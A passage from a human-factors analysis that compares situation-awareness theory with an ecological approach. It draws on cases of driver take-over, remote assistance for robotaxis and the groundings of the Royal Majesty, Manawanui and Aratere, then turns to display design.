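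Endsley's account predicts both findings. Drivers with little to do look away, which reduces their Level 1 SA, and passive drivers understand less of what they do see. Flach would add that a driver who isn't steering has lost a source of information. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* offers some support for this. When the car steered, people looked further ahead and followed each point on the road for less time. The researchers suggest that steering helps people predict where the car will go, and that they look further ahead to compensate when they aren't steering.

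Flach emphasises this kind of link between action and perception, but it is a hypothesis about why gaze changed, and looking further ahead doesn't necessarily mean knowing less. Automation removes the steering and the small decisions that go with it together, so comparing automated with manual driving can't show which loss matters more.

DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, tested making the limits of the automation visible in advance, which both theories would recommend. Sixteen drivers learned to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail. Before these failures, they changed how they monitored the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did before unpredictable ones. Endsley would credit the training, which improved the drivers' mental models, while Flach would credit the road, where they could see that a limit was coming.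 The drivers needed both, and the study can't separate the two because all the drivers had the training.

### Crashes with partial automation

NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. Its investigators sorted 467 crashes into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
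- In 145, the car left the road where grip was low, such as on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

The third group clearly shows lost mode awareness, because the drivers thought the car was steering when it wasn't. The low-grip crashes fit Flach's approach better, because a driver could have known exactly which mode the car was in and where the road went, and still have driven too fast for the surface.

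In 59 of the frontal crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. This suggests inattention but doesn't prove it, because some of the Tesla drivers may have been looking straight at the hazard, as the test-track drivers were. A warning to watch the road wouldn't have helped drivers who were already looking much. The counts also can't show whether Autopilot made crashes more likely, because they include no comparable group of people driving by hand.

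NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how many conditions it could operate in. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. Further crashes led NHTSA to open a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In October 2025, the agency began investigating traffic violations, such as running red lights, by cars using Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system, which needs constant human supervision despite its name.

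Better monitoring of drivers doesn't remove the problem. Ford's BlueCruise lets people take their hands off the wheel on certain roads while a camera checks where they are looking. NHTSA and the NTSB both investigated two 2024 crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. We can't tell from two crashes how many others the camera prevented.

Regulators have nevertheless concentrated on drivers' eyes and hands, which a car can check. United Nations Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, requires partially automated cars to detect when drivers disengage and to give increasingly urgent warnings. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory standard with similar checks. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, which don't require partially automated cars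 to monitor the driver.

These checks can also cause problems. Many cars detect hands by measuring small forces on the steering wheel, but too much force switches the automation off. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user described how hard it was to avoid switching off Autopilot by accident while "trying to show the car that I have my hands on the steering wheel". A check meant to keep drivers alert can therefore lead to the same mode confusion as in the 111 Tesla crashes. Another user had forgotten to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, and the car beeped and then told them to take over. Vasta and Biondi's results suggest that such lapses are common. If the car responds by handing back control, it does so just after the driver has failed to pay attention.

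### Taking over when asked

Drivers may look away from the road under conditional automation, so it matters how quickly they can return to driving. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and three colleagues pooled 129 studies of take-over time, which usually runs from the car's request until the person first steers, brakes or otherwise takes control. The average was about 2.7 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were quicker if the situation was urgent, if they had been through a take-over before, or if the request came as a sound or vibration.

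Designers have to plan for slow drivers, so an average of 2.7 seconds is a poor guide. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked people in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening, and they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The slowest weren't necessarily less able, since with no danger ahead they had time to finish what they were doing and look around first.

Drivers can also take hold of the wheel much faster than they can find out what is going on. In 2017 Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic, each lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars they had seen on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was going relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving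 at 20 seconds.

Speed matters because it is what turns a layout into a prediction. Suppose two cars, on different occasions, are 60 metres behind in the next lane. One is travelling at the driver's own speed, and the other is 6 metres per second faster and will be alongside in ten seconds. A driver who knows only where the car is can't tell whether it is safe to change lanes. In Endsley's terms, people recover much of their Level 1 SA within several seconds, but the information they need for Level 3 SA takes longer. (Watching clips on a monitor is not driving, so the exact times may differ on the road.)

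Drivers take even longer to regain steady control of the car. In a simulator experiment published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to become stable after a take-over. So a driver may have both hands on the wheel after three seconds and a fair idea of the traffic after ten, but not steer normally for more than half a minute.

In 2019 Merat and another group of researchers proposed definitions that combine control and attention:

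- Drivers are in the loop if they are in physical control of the car and monitoring the driving situation.
- They are on the loop if they are monitoring the situation but not in physical control.
- They are out of the loop if they aren't monitoring the situation, whether or not they are in physical control.

By this definition, a person who steers by hand while reading a message is out of the loop, and someone who attentively supervises a partially automated car is on the loop. The definition usefully separates loss of control from loss of attention. Its weak point is the word "monitoring", which can be read in two ways. If it means looking at the road, the 21 drivers who crashed on the test track were on the loop until impact. If it means understanding what the road requires, researchers need more than a gaze camera to measure it.

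UN Regulation 157, which covers conditional automation on motorways, generally gives people at least ten seconds to take over. The car has to keep driving after it asks them to take over, and if they don't respond, it must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, except in an emergency. It also has to check that the person is available, through signs such as eye movements or use of the controls, and ask them to take over if it can't confirm this. Ten seconds is nearly four times the average take-over time, but only about half the time Lu's participants needed to judge speeds well.

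A car that stops by itself reduces the danger from a driver who takes over late, but not from one who takes over quickly and badly. In 2013 Christian Gold and his colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time decided faster but generally handled the take-over worse. A rule that rewarded fast take-overs could therefore make driving less safe.

In Britain, the person in the driving seat bears part of the legal risk of responding late. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, this "user-in-charge" isn't responsible for how the car drives while an authorised system is in control, but becomes responsible again once the time allowed to respond to a takeover request has ended. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Given Lu's results, a person could become responsible for the driving before knowing how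 fast the surrounding traffic is moving.

Endsley's theory predicts this pattern well, with perception returning before comprehension and projection. Flach questions whether "take-over time" describes the driver at all. Take-over time changes with the urgency of the situation, so an average across 129 studies partly reflects which emergencies researchers chose to stage. Designers would do better to ask whether the car issues a take-over request early enough for the driver to regain control before the action boundary.

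Drivers' steering may have been slow to stabilise because they needed to feel the car respond as well as know where everything was, which would favour Flach, or because they were still finding out what was around them. The second explanation is plausible because, in the experiment by Merat and colleagues, drivers' eye movements also took time to settle when the car had handed back control because they were looking away. If drivers watched the road carefully for 30 seconds before taking over and still steered badly, lack of knowledge would be a much less convincing explanation.

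### Helping a driverless car from a distance

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, but its operator usually employs people who can help it remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and his office published their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Remote staff generally give advice and don't steer or brake. The delays below are for a signal travelling one way between the vehicle and the person.

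| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Answer questions and advise; a US team can move a stopped car | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise only | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a course or approve one the vehicle proposes | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
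| Motional | Advise | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the fullest account of the job. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to an agent, and it can use or reject the answer. Agents don't continuously watch any car. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. One person couldn't reasonably supervise that many cars, but agents only answer requests. Whether 43 is too many depends on how often the cars send requests, and all seven companies declined to give the senator that figure.

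Tesla gives its remote staff more power by letting them control a car directly after everything else has failed. The company's letter calls this "the final escalation manoeuvre", according to NDTV's *Tesla Admits Remote Human Operators Control Its Self-Driving Cars*. Staff can take control only at 2 mph or less, according to TechSpot's *Tesla admits remote humans can sometimes take control*. At Waymo, only the US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

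Markey's office is particularly worried about the delays, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, which applies when the agent is steering. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time, which could matter next to a pedestrian. For an agent answering a question from a stopped car, a quarter of a second is short compared with the time needed to understand the scene. Lu's participants needed at least seven seconds just to learn where the other cars were. Unlike a driver who looks up from a book, the agent hasn't felt the car brake or turn and may never have seen that street.

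Companies show some concern for these workers' attention in the working conditions they set. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), Interiano writes that the company's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts but leave their desks during breaks, and that the company limits irrelevant conversation and the use of personal devices where they work. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. This sensible fallback should prevent harm when an answer is missing, but it is harder to guard against a wrong answer.

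### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

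All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In this case, the car did the right thing at first, then followed advice that undid it. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received old information over a slow connection. Neither explanation seems especially likely. The agent worked in Michigan, where the delay is shorter than from abroad, and the lights were flashing and the arms were out before the car requested advice, so even a picture a quarter of a second old should have shown them.

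Saying the agent lost SA would only restate that the answer was wrong. Perhaps the signals were hard to see on the screen (a Level 1 SA failure), or the agent saw them but misunderstood what the question meant by "active" (a Level 2 SA failure). Other cars may also have misled the agent, since three had passed the bus after the Waymo stopped and a fourth passed before the agent replied. The human drivers of those cars could see the bus directly, so working remotely can't be the only reason people make this mistake.

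Endsley's account suggests giving the agent a better view and more time to form a picture of the scene. Flach would look first at what the situation allowed. The car was stopped, so the agent didn't have to answer quickly. Waiting would have caused only a short delay, whereas a mistaken "No" could have put a child in front of a moving car. Yet the question was worded as if both answers were equally safe. If the software had required a second check before passing a bus, one person's misunderstanding would have mattered less. The two approaches lead to different fixes, but we can't tell from this case which is right until investigators establish what the agent saw.

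Waymo's problem with school buses also extends beyond one answer. In December 2025 it recalled its cars to update the software. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update.

Remote staff can be useful after a failure. In another crash the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a student, who suffered minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The person doing that job has to understand what has happened, but taking a few seconds to do so matters much less after a collision than before one.

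### When the car doesn't ask

If people help a car only on request, the car has to recognise when it needs help. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a separate incident on Highway 280, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. From 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, but pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

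KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the state's explanation, which refers to "recurring incursions" into construction zones, similar incidents in May and the corrective action that followed them. The explanation doesn't mention remote staff. Whether any of the cars requested help in November isn't public. If their software classified the closed lanes as open, nothing would have triggered a request, and since agents don't monitor the cars, no person would have known until it was too late to help.

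A driver who stops watching has failed in a duty to monitor, but Waymo's agents have no such duty. Testing their SA in the minutes before the cars entered the closure would be pointless, because nobody had given them anything to be aware of. An account of the whole system explains more here than an account of any one person's knowledge. The car determines which situations people find out about, so they are least likely to hear about the ones it has misread.

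Constant human monitoring would close that gap, but it would recreate the vigilance problem for office staff. China has moved partway toward such monitoring. Its transport ministry's 2023 guidelines let fully automated taxis operate with remote safety staff instead of a person on board, but require at least one such person for every three cars. That is about 14 times as many people per car as Waymo has on duty. The higher ratio doesn't imply a proportional gain in safety, because it is hard to watch three screens for a whole shift when almost nothing goes wrong.

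Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when a car drives with no user-in-charge, a licensed operating company will be responsible for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them. The company will decide how much of the detection people should do.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced legislation on where remote staff work, how long signals take, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report. Better reporting would at least show how often cars request help. But a qualified agent in Michigan with a fast connection could still have given the wrong answer about the bus, so lawmakers would also need to consider what the agent can see and what the car does with the reply.

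## What happens to people who supervise automated ships?

Ships' officers usually have far longer than drivers to notice a problem. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had about 33 hours, but the ship still ran aground.

### The *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), an autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track and used positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. A little over an hour into the voyage, the receiver permanently lost its satellite signal because the antenna cable had separated at its connector. Investigators never established how this happened, but the cable ran loose across the roof of the bridge, where someone could have tripped over it.

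The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one using compass heading and speed. The autopilot kept using these positions, so it no longer corrected for the wind and sea pushing the ship west. At 10:25 the next evening, the ship grounded on a shoal near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

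A drift of 17 miles over 33 hours is about half a knot sideways, or less than two degrees off course, which nobody could have felt. The receiver's warning was a one-second chirp, followed by the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what the letters meant, but the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where they sat, and the installer hadn't connected a louder external alarm. The map on the console looked the same as before.

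The autopilot also made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if the GPS receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. At half a knot of drift, a correct GPS position would have set off the alarm in about 13 minutes. But the receiver was now doing dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions agreed.

The GPS receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer hadn't programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The designers had expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions. In terms of distributed SA, the receiver held the crucial information but never passed it to the autopilot in a usable form.

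### Explaining the signs away

When the officers had seen the GPS fail before, the map had usually jumped about and the position alarm had sounded, which they called "chopping". They had learned to expect GPS failures to be obvious. In Endsley's terms, their mental model had made correct predictions until then, so they had no reason to revise it.

On the second evening, the chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. A target appeared on the radar at about the right time, distance and bearing. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, but he assumed it was the right buoy. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected.

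The next officer on watch had more signs that the ship was off course. His lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy either, but told the captain that he had. He later said that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the ship sailed through it.

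Endsley's levels separate these mistakes quite well. Missing the letters on the receiver was a Level 1 SA failure. The errors involving the buoy and the red lights were mostly Level 2 SA failures, because people saw these signs but misunderstood them. Both officers therefore projected a safe passage up the traffic lane (Level 3 SA). A count that classified the accident by its first error would record only the missed letters and omit the later errors.

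The NTSB blamed passive monitoring for the missed opportunities and described the modern watch officer as "out of the control loop". This explanation is only partly convincing, because these officers were fairly active. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and the captain visited or phoned the bridge several times during the evening. But the hourly positions came from the same GPS receiver that supplied the screen, so the chart and the screen would agree even if the receiver was wrong. The captain's checks depended on that receiver too, because the captain looked at the chart and the screen and asked officers who were relying on both.

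An ecological analysis would therefore start with what the crew could discover by following this routine. Someone could have plotted positions perfectly all night without learning that the GPS had failed. The depth alarm gave no warning either, because someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting of three metres, it would have sounded several times, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding.

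But the crew could have discovered the ship's true position. The ship had a second radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position when the captain had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the gap at 5 pm should have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The second officer could also have seen Nantucket on his radar by changing its range from 6 miles to 12.

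The layout of the bridge helps explain why the officers weren't forced to notice the error. But we need something like Endsley's account of expectations to explain why an officer who had heard about strange lights and missed a buoy didn't turn a knob. He was convinced he already knew where he was. The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display".

### HMNZS *Manawanui*

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship *Manawanui* was surveying the seabed beside a reef off Upolu, Samoa. At about 6:15 pm it was heading towards the reef, roughly half a nautical mile away, when the officer in charge of steering tried to turn right. The ship kept going straight. He increased the power and then ordered full power astern, but the ship sped up from about 6 knots to nearly 11 and hit the reef. It caught fire, capsized and sank. All 75 people on board survived.

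HMNZS Manawanui was still on autopilot when its crew tried to stop it from hitting a reef. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the head of the navy said that the crew hadn't realised the autopilot was on and had mistaken the ship's lack of response for a failure of the thruster controls. (The main thrusters were propellers that swivel to push in different directions.) The bridge recorder showed that, a minute before the first impact, the officer had ordered 100% power astern while both thrusters were still pushing the ship ahead. It seems that his attempts to stop the ship drove it faster towards the reef.

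According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, the crew switched from hand steering to autopilot, back to hand steering and then to autopilot again within nine minutes. They made the last change only 99 seconds before the failed turn. The crew were busy and had recently been steering by hand, so long hours of passive watching can't explain their mode confusion.

The crew also had reasons to suspect the thrusters. A thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand, and about a minute before the failed turn the officer and his supervisor had been discussing drills for machinery breakdowns. Both may have made the crew quicker to think of a mechanical fault, much as a windshear warning seems to have misled the Northwest crew at Detroit.

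In terms of Endsley's levels, the crew either failed to perceive the autopilot mode or forgot it (Level 1 SA). They then misunderstood why the ship wasn't turning (Level 2 SA), and wrongly expected more power to stop it (Level 3 SA). They understood the world outside much better than they understood the machine. They knew they were in danger, and the officer correctly reported that the ship was doing 10 knots and accelerating.

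The equipment did provide some evidence of the mode. On autopilot, the starboard thruster steered while the port one stayed in line with the ship, and the court used this pattern to work out the mode from the recording. An officer could in principle have done the same, but it would have been hard to do while the ship was heading for a reef. How far the display was to blame depends on how clearly it showed that the autopilot was on.

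The first step in the drill for a thruster failure was to take the ship out of autopilot. Thruster failure was not the actual fault, but following that drill would have let the crew regain control without understanding what had gone wrong. Instead they left the autopilot on until about ten minutes after the first impact, when someone on the bridge asked about taking the ship "out of auto".

This supports Flach's suggestion that designers should look beyond what people know. A drill can help because it works even when the person's picture of the situation is wrong. But people still have to remember to do it, and the New Zealand Defence Force inquiry found serious gaps in training. The captain and the supervising officer lacked the ship-specific endorsement they were supposed to have. The officer who was steering had one, but hadn't completed the courses required for it.

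The inquiry also said that the supervisor had "inadequate situational awareness", and it linked this to a poor understanding of how the ship worked and to missing thruster training. Without those specifics, the phrase might look like the circular explanation that Flach warned about. The court avoided looking for a single "root cause" because it feared this would draw attention away from how different factors had combined. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve contributing factors. The NZ Herald nevertheless called human error and the failure to disengage the autopilot the "root cause".

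### Knowing what is wrong and being unable to stop it

In a third accident, by contrast, the crew noticed the problem fairly quickly. The ferry *Aratere* ran aground near Picton, New Zealand, on 21 June 2024 with 48 people on board. Nobody was hurt. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) investigated the accident.

A captain refreshing their knowledge of the ferry pressed a button to make the autopilot turn three degrees to the right. But the ferry had passed the point for that turn 36 seconds earlier, and the autopilot had already moved on to the next one, a 34-degree turn. The ferry began turning towards the shore. The supervising captain noticed after 31 seconds and told the helmsperson to take over and steer hard to the left.

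The helmsperson pressed the takeover button, but nothing happened. The ferry had received a new steering system a few weeks earlier. It would hand over control only if the wheel's setting was within two degrees of the autopilot's, or if someone held the button down for five seconds. The autopilot was steering right, so to use the first method, the crew would have had to turn the wheel towards the shore before they could turn away from it. Nobody had trained them in either method, and they had made 83 crossings since the change without finding out that they needed to know.

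Until the captain looked at the chart display, this was a failure of SA. After that, the bridge crew knew where the ship was going, what was steering it and what would happen if they did nothing. They lacked general knowledge about how the controls worked, and Endsley doesn't count general knowledge as SA. They might have scored very well in a SAGAT freeze at that moment. Flach's question about which actions are available fits the problem better, because the crew effectively could no longer steer with the wheel.

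Endsley's theory allows for such cases, but this one shows why a supervisor needs to practise taking control as well as recognising when to do it. TAIC later criticised Interislander, the ferry's operator, for not working out how the new system differed from the old one. The company had regarded the new system as a like-for-like replacement.

### More time, and a slower machine

Supervisors in these accidents had between two minutes and a day and a half to avoid running aground, compared with three seconds for the driver in the truck example.

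| Case | First sign of trouble | Time from then to impact | When someone understood the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car and stopped truck (invented) | The truck comes into view | 3 seconds | Depends on the driver |
| *Aratere* | The ferry begins the wrong turn | About 2 minutes 20 seconds | After 31 seconds |
| *Manawanui* | The ship doesn't respond to the order to turn | About 3 minutes | About 10 minutes after impact |
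| *Royal Majesty* | The GPS receiver shows "DR" and "SOL" | About 33 hours | After impact |

The extra minutes help less than they seem to, because ships respond slowly. On the *Aratere*, the captain ordered full power astern 41 seconds after noticing the wrong turn. The first propeller took another 21 seconds to start turning astern, and the second took 38. At 13 knots, the ferry would have covered about 400 metres in the 62 seconds between the captain noticing the turn and the first propeller starting to slow the ship. An action boundary at sea can therefore be far from the hazard, and a ship may cross it while everything still looks calm.

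Extra time also helps only if something prompts people to use it. When a car drifts out of its lane, the problem soon becomes obvious, but the *Royal Majesty* could drift off course for a day in open ocean without encountering anything that contradicted the screen. Hazards are rarer at sea, so officers get less practice at handling them and have more time to grow to trust their equipment. The ship's GPS had worked well for about three and a half years, apart from the episodes of chopping.

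Unlike cars, ships can have several people keeping watch, which is a large advantage. Suppose that each of three people has a 50% chance of missing a sign. If they look independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight, but if they all rely on the same faulty screen, the chance may still be close to one in two. On the *Royal Majesty*, the lookouts were the most independent source of information on the bridge, but the second officer did not pass their reports of lights on to anyone, including the captain.

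Extra people can also be a distraction. The *Manawanui* had a supervisor on the bridge to keep the survey safe. The steering officer said a question from this supervisor had distracted him, and the New Zealand Defence Force inquiry agreed that there had been better times to ask it. A third person on the *Queen of the North* might have caught the missed turn, but only if that person had not relied on what the officer already believed.

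### Moving the watch ashore

Staff at a remote operations centre do some or all of this work away from the ship, following its position, machinery and surrounding traffic on screens. Depending on the ship, they may answer alarms, talk to other vessels, change the route or take over the steering. Some centres support a crew on board, while others are meant to replace it.

People who supervise a ship from an office don't feel it roll or vibrate, and they hear only what microphones pick up. The captain of the *Royal Majesty* was at his desk when he felt the ship lean, and he ran to the bridge before anyone called him. Someone on shore would have needed an alarm or a camera to learn the same thing. The lookouts also noticed discoloured water without searching for it on an instrument. Cameras can show the sea, but designers have to decide where to point them and how much detail to send.

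Shore staff may also lack local knowledge. An officer who regularly sails to Boston can learn that red lights aren't usually visible from the traffic lanes. Someone on shore who joins the voyage halfway through, after dealing with a different ship in a different sea, may not realize that seeing red lights there is unusual.

Supervising the *Royal Majesty* from shore wouldn't by itself have corrected the error in its position. Ships now broadcast their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but those positions normally come from the ship's own satellite receiver. A shore centre that relied on AIS could have seen the same false positions as the crew, following the same apparently safe track. Coastal radar or another independent source would be much more useful than a second display of the ship's own data.

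Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have used the term "ship sense" for an experienced navigator's feel for how a ship is behaving in the wind, water and space around it. The idea is close to the ecological approach because it concerns how well the navigator's actions fit the ship and its surroundings. It also suggests why a screen showing every relevant number might not replace being on board, although being on board doesn't ensure that people use the extra information available there. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* trusted the screen even though he was on board and lookouts were describing the sea to him.

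*Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology*, by Man, Lundh and MacKinnon, makes the most explicit use of ecological ideas and includes the supervision of unmanned ships among its cases. Like Flach, they trace much research on people and computers to Saussure's two-part theory of signs. They classify Endsley's model as a psychological account based on information processing and want researchers to add sociological and ecological accounts to it.

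Their broader complaint is that shipping companies introduce technology faster than anyone adapts it to the people who use it, and that the usual response to an accident is more training and new procedures. The *Aratere* is a good example of the first problem. Training was a weakness in all three accidents, so improving it is more than a token response. But training officers to notice two small letters in another room is a poor substitute for a proper alarm.

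### How many ships can one person supervise?

Man and colleagues describe MUNIN as a European research project on whether autonomous unmanned ships were feasible. It planned for one shore operator to monitor about six ships. Waymo has 43 cars for each remote agent, but its agents only answer requests, while a shore operator who is supposed to notice problems has to keep track of all six ships.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the six ships needs 20 minutes of attention once a day, at a random time. The operator would be busy for only two hours a day, yet about one problem in eight would overlap with a problem on another ship. Real problems are also less evenly spread, because fog or a storm can affect several ships in the same area at once. The average workload would therefore be a misleading guide to how many staff a centre needs.

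Some evidence about the job comes from ferries that already cross and dock automatically with navigators on board. Erik Veitch, Ole Andreas Alsos and two colleagues interviewed nine designers of such technology and five navigators from two partially automated ferries. The navigators saw themselves as backups who took over when the automation couldn't handle a situation. The designers described them as part of a larger control system, but gave little weight to the skills and rules of thumb the navigators used to take over.

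Five navigators are too few to show how common this view is, and they could still look out of the window. Interviews also can't show how well people would take control after hours of monitoring. The mismatch still matters, because a designer who thinks of takeover as pressing a button may overlook what a navigator has to know beforehand. In a review of 42 studies of autonomous ships, Veitch and Alsos concluded that human operators are an active part of keeping these ships safe, not just a backup, and that shore staff will need new skills and training.

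An experiment could help separate Endsley's and Flach's explanations of what shore operators lose. One group could supervise a simulated ship from ordinary screens, while another also felt its motion and heard its engines. If the second group handled the ship better but scored no higher on SAGAT, the motion and sound would seem to help people control the ship in a way that SAGAT's questions didn't capture. If the second group did better on both, Endsley's account would be enough.

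### What counts as ample time?

Remotely supervised shipping has started with short, familiar routes. The Norwegian electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* entered commercial service in 2022, carrying fertiliser from a factory at Porsgrunn to the nearby port of Brevik. Two electric vessels built for the grocery company ASKO carry lorry trailers across the Oslofjord. All three began with crews on board and support from a centre on shore, which let engineers test the automation while the crew could take over.

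Under the International Maritime Organization's code, which is still voluntary, remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" before they take control. The accidents suggest that meeting both conditions could be hard.

On the open ocean, a shore operator might have an hour to understand a problem and call a colleague. In the channel near Picton, the ship ran aground 140 seconds after the wrong turn. If the engines need up to 38 seconds to reverse thrust, about 100 seconds remain for an operator to notice the turn, leave any other ship they were dealing with, work out what is happening and take control. The ship also needs time and distance to slow down after the propellers reverse, so the real limit is shorter.

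A single figure for "ample time" would therefore be too long for some waters or too short for others. An operating company could instead assign one person to several ships in mid-ocean and a full bridge team to each ship near land. It could also slow ships before they reached a narrow channel, which would give the people on shore more time even if they noticed problems no sooner.

The requirement for "sufficient information" may be the harder one to check. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a detailed map, regular position reports and all the time they needed. An inspector visiting the bridge that afternoon might well have concluded that they were fully informed.

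## What should a supervisor's displays and duties look like on each view?

On the *Royal Majesty*, the electronic map looked the same whether the ship's position came from satellites or from an estimate that drifted further off every hour. A designer who started from Endsley's theory would ask what the officers needed to know, and would make the loss of the satellite signal obvious. A designer who started from Flach's critique would look first at the ship and the sea. The map might then show a circle around the ship that grew as its position became less certain, until the circle reached the shoals near Nantucket.

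### Designing for situation awareness

Endsley and Debra Jones turned the three-level model into a design method in their textbook *Designing for Situation Awareness*. The designer uses goal-directed task analysis to list what the operator needs to know, then arranges the displays by goal. An officer deciding whether to give way to another ship should find that ship's bearing, speed and predicted path in one place, even if they come from three instruments.

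Displays should also present meaning and forecasts directly. A screen can support Level 2 SA by showing that the ship is 300 metres off its track, so the officer doesn't have to compare its position with the plan. It can support Level 3 SA by showing where the ship will be in ten minutes. Endsley and Jones want an overview that stays visible, because someone absorbed in one goal has to notice when another becomes more urgent.

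For automation, they recommend few modes, an obvious indication of the current one, and a continuing role for the person in controlling the system. They advise against letting operators queue tasks far in advance, a practice that slowed recovery in the experiment with coloured boxes. On the *Manawanui*, their advice might have put the autopilot's status beside the steering controls, where an officer trying to turn the ship would be looking.

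The method depends on having experienced people to interview. That is a problem for a job such as supervising six unmanned ships from an office, which hardly anyone has done.

### Ecological interface design

Jens Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente developed ecological interface design around 1990, originally for process plants. In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (2018), van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, including Flach, describe how they adapted it to aircraft and other vehicles. The designer begins by analysing what the system is for, which laws govern it and what it can do. This analysis doesn't require a description of anyone's present tasks, so it also suits jobs that don't exist yet.

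The main tool is Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes one system at five levels. The small version below is for a ship that has to avoid other ships. It simplifies the analyses by van Paassen and colleagues and by Procee, Borst and colleagues (2018), who designed a ship display in *Using Augmented Reality to Improve Collision Avoidance and Resolution*.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
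| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Deliver the cargo on time without a collision |
| Abstract function | The principles that determine success | Motion over the ground brings the ship closer to port; motion relative to other ships determines whether it hits them |
| Generalised function | The processes involved | Steering, changing speed, detecting other ships |
| Physical function | The equipment and its limits | Rudder, engine, radar, autopilot |
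| Physical form | The equipment's location and condition | A radar aerial partly hidden behind a mast |

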